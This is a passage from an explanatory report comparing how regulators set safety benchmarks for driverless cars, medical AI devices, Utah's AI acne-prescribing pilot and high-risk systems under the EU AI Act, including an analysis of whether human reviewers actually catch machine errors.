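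A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, or roughly a quarter of the American death rate. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet met the suggested rate, a company would need about 900 million miles without a death, more than three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Since the rate is meant for cars entering the market, a company has to rely on simulations and smaller tests to argue that its cars meet it.

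The same regulation sets exact requirements for particular manoeuvres. When another road user cuts in front, the car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is at least:

closing speed / (2 × braking rate) + reaction time + half the time the brakes take to reach full force

For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, the car must cope with any gap of 1.64 seconds or more. With the same brakes, a person who took 1.5 seconds to react, the time the regulation uses elsewhere for other traffic, would need about 3 seconds. The EU therefore asks for an overall risk no higher than today's, but for reactions faster than any human driver's. The stricter standard for reactions makes sense because a machine can easily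 react that fast.

### The three options Britain considered

The Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) came out of a long review by the bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain. They asked which of three standards driverless cars should meet, and no option won a majority of the 89 responses:

| Standard | Share of responses |
|---|---|
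| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 25% |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | 6% |
| Safer than the average driver | 27% |
| A variation on these, or another approach | 43% |

Several developers feared that requiring self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver would keep useful ones off the road, as RAND also argued from its simulation. Insurers and a road safety charity replied that the public would expect more. Nobody here argued that economic or social benefits could justify more road injuries, so the looser standard that some philosophers defend for medical AI had no support.

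The Law Commissions pointed out that British society doesn't simply accept the average driver's record, which includes the crashes of drunk and disqualified drivers. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. If a driverless car only had to match the average, occasional crashes like those drunk drivers cause would become an accepted part of the system. A victim's family would find that hard to hear, but a car that halved the number of such crashes would still save lives.

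The "fault accident" option could be barely stricter than the average, though it attracted a few people because it seemed clearly stricter than that and easier to measure than "competent and careful". In the earlier example, half of all drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and half have 16. If they cause all of these crashes themselves and each drive 10,000 miles a year, about 96% of the careful drivers and 85% of the dangerous ones cause no crash in any one year. The drivers with a clean year would go on to have about 9.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 10 for all drivers. One clean year is mostly luck, so this comparator would need records covering many years.

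Other respondents wanted the machine compared with the vehicle it would replace. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, suggested human-driven cars with the latest driver assistance. Others said a driverless bus should have to match other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole.

The Law Commissions concluded that choosing the safety standard for self-driving cars was a political decision that a minister should make. They also wanted the standard to be measurable, and expected it to matter most once the cars were on the road, when a regulator could compare actual injuries.

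### Careful and competent, without a number

The government chose the careful and competent driver as its standard. The Department for Transport's 2024 consultation response, *Self-driving vehicles*, classed 56% of 66 responses as supportive and 39% as opposed. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. The department argued that a higher standard could stifle the technology and that the public wouldn't accept a lower one. It also described the standard as a backstop that would hold companies responsible in situations no official test had covered. A general phrase suits that purpose because nobody can list every situation in advance.

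The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without driverless vehicles. The second aim is useful because a driverless minibus could drive as well as a careful motorist and still make the roads more dangerous if it replaced a bus with a better safety record.

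The Department for Transport published the ten draft principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most describe good driving, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. Under others, companies should keep vehicles within their design limits and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one.

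Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The Department for Transport declined, for several reasons:

- British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Risk varies by type of road, and local collision data are unreliable in places.
- Collision figures arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

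These are good reasons to leave a number out of the authorisation test. They apply less to the yearly report on the fleet's performance that the Act also requires, because a large fleet would soon have enough injury crashes to compare.

The department's alternative is to test behaviour. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to train as examiners. But examiners can learn a lot about a person from a short drive because someone who handles roundabouts well can usually also recognise a horse. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about software, which can handle a thousand roundabouts and still fail to recognise a horse.

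Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That is the right group for this standard, but someone will have to estimate its crash rate, because nobody has mileage figures for such drivers.

### What the public thinks the phrase means

The government also paid for research on how the public understands the standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that earlier consultation had shown "a lack of understanding and clear definition" of it. The researchers then held six workshops, three for drivers and three for non-drivers, with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk.

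The share of workshop participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. During the workshops, they talked to experts and saw a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average. The added support came only once people understood that the benchmark was higher than the average driver, so it shows support for that explanation more than for the phrase. There were few participants, so the percentages are only a rough guide to national opinion.

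Participants disagreed about how good a careful and competent driver is. One thought half of all drivers met that description, while others had the top 5% in mind. The researchers recommend telling people that the benchmark means the very best drivers. The draft principles set a much lower standard, since a driver can be sober, attentive and law-abiding without being among the best. If ministers advertise the higher standard but approve cars against the lower one, the difference will become clear after the first serious crash.

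When asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 workshop participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Under the UN rules the manufacturer writes the safety case, so public trust will probably depend on how independent and thorough the audits are.

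### How American medical devices reach the market

A company can sell most medical devices in the United States without ever comparing them with a doctor. The FDA has three main routes to the market:

- **Clearance**, known as 510(k), covers most devices of moderate risk. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and the new one must be as safe and effective.
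- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks, and later products can use the device as their predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for the highest risks. The company needs scientific evidence, normally from clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective. Federal rules define effectiveness in terms of clinically significant results for a significant portion of the target population.

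Most AI devices have come through clearance, which requires equivalence to a device already on the market. IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, had no such predicate in 2018, so it went through De Novo classification after the trial with fixed targets for sensitivity and specificity. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 as equivalent to IDx-DR. EyeArt's maker still had to supply clinical performance data, because the FDA had required them for this type of device. Neither company had to show that its program was as good as an ophthalmologist.

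Using an earlier device as the comparator lets the company test both products on the same images, and the FDA doesn't have to decide which doctors to recruit. But if the first device in a series of clearances was mediocre, its successors can be mediocre too, and small permitted losses in performance can add up from one clearance to the next.

For some products, the baseline is doctors' own performance. The FDA's rule for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images requires test results showing that readers perform better with the software than without it. These tests compare readers using the software only with unaided readers, and they measure accuracy rather than patients' health. Outside premarket approval, companies seldom have to show that a diagnostic program leads to fewer deaths or complications, which would take a trial more like the Swedish mammography trial.

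Some software that advises health professionals doesn't need FDA review because the professional is expected to check its recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded these programs, provided that they don't analyse images or signals and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Congress relied on the professional's judgment instead of requiring evidence that the programs work.

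### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried reducing human review in steps. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

1. A physician approves every one of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it.
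2. Up to the 500th, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can cause. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a renewal starts from a doctor's earlier decision.

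The stages are too short to rule out uncommon errors. If physicians find no harmful mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 300 harmful mistakes if the service went on to treat 50,000 people. A weekly sample will catch a sudden, widespread fault but could miss a low, steady error rate. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the physician will find no errors in about four weeks out of five.

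That may be acceptable for acne cream, where a mistake usually means irritated skin or a delay. The same numbers would be far too small for blood thinners. Another weakness is that a physician who approves a prescription has already seen the AI's choice. A stronger test would have physicians prescribe independently for some of the same patients, then compare their decisions with the AI's. It would also measure the physicians' own error rate, which can't be calculated from approvals.

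### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve a level of accuracy "appropriate" for their purpose and maintain it throughout their life. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a human baseline for comparison. Providers must state in the product's instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used.

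The word "appropriate" leaves the central question to the provider, technical standards and eventually the courts, though a single number would hardly work for both a tumour detector and a program that ranks job applicants. As in the invented clinic, a declared accuracy figure is of little use to a hospital unless the provider also reports misses and false alarms separately and gives a baseline for comparison.

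Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors.

The original Act applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the change, so a company should check the current consolidated text for its deadline.

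### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

The AI Act, the American exemption and the first stage of Utah's pilot all rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Research published in 2026 has strengthened the argument that this is a flawed safeguard. It runs roughly as follows:

- A reviewer protects patients only if she notices the machine's errors and doesn't introduce too many of her own.
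- Reviewers often fail at this, especially when they are busy or have come to trust the machine.
- Therefore a rule shouldn't accept a reviewer's presence as a substitute for proof that the machine is accurate.

The experiments on human-machine pairs and the radiologists who came to reject far fewer of their program's findings are good evidence for the second premise. The first is easy to overlook because people tend to count only the errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a program writes 10,000 prescriptions and gets 200 wrong, and a doctor who reviews them adds 98 errors by changing 1% of the correct ones for the worse. If she catches 80% of the program's mistakes, 40 remain and the total falls from 200 to 138. If she catches only 20%, 160 remain and the total rises to 258. When all errors do equal harm, she has to catch more than 49% of the program's mistakes for her review to reduce the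 total harm.

One reply is that a safeguard shouldn't be judged by its average accuracy. A doctor may add little in ordinary cases and still stop a bizarre prescription that would have killed someone. If the mistakes she catches are ten times as harmful as the ones she introduces, she needs to catch only about 5% of them to do more good than harm. She can also notice when the patient doesn't match the record, and she gives patients someone to question and hold responsible. Froomkin and colleagues would add that medicine needs practising doctors to discover errors that machines share.

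These are strong reasons to keep clinicians involved, but they don't justify assuming that any clinician will do. A clinician who is nominally in charge of a program but has no time to check it provides little protection, and she may take the blame for its errors. It would be better to treat oversight as part of the product and test it. A hospital could slip known errors into the review queue and measure how many the staff catch at their normal workload, much as airports test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. A regulator could then give the company credit for the share of errors caught. If that share were very low, the company would have to show that the program was safe enough without review.

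### Who has to prove what

| Rule | Comparator | Proof before use | Checks afterwards | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | Competent and careful driver | Audited safety case, supported by tests | Incident reports and yearly data | Which model of that driver to use |
| British driving law | Careful and competent drivers, and road safety without the vehicles | Behaviour judged against safety principles | Yearly government report | How good that driver is, in numbers |
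| EU driving rule of 2022 | Manual driving in comparable conditions | Safety case and set manoeuvres | Manufacturer's reports | How to prove a very low death rate in advance |
| American device clearance | An earlier device | Substantial equivalence | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Whether the first device was good enough |
| Utah pilot | The reviewing physician's judgment | None beyond the physician's approval of each early prescription | Reviews, then a weekly sample | How often the physicians themselves are wrong |
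| EU AI Act | None named | Documented accuracy and human oversight | Provider's monitoring and incident reports | What level is "appropriate" |

The driving rules name a human standard, but the medical and general rules mostly don't. One reason may be that decades of prosecuting bad drivers had already given the law a description of good driving. Another possible reason is that a crash is easier to recognise as an error than a wrong diagnosis, which experts may disagree about.

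All of these rules require the developer to supply at least some evidence at the start. They differ more in who has to find the errors later. A driverless car company must record what its cars do and report serious events, even if nobody complains. A device company must report deaths and serious injuries that its product may have contributed to, but if a program wrongly clears a patient, often nobody connects the later illness with the software. The patient then carries much of the burden of proof, usually without knowing that a machine made the decision.

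None of the rules specifies how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. An approval under any of them can therefore show that a regulator found the errors tolerable without showing whether the balance between false alarms and misses suits a particular hospital's patients or a particular city's streets.
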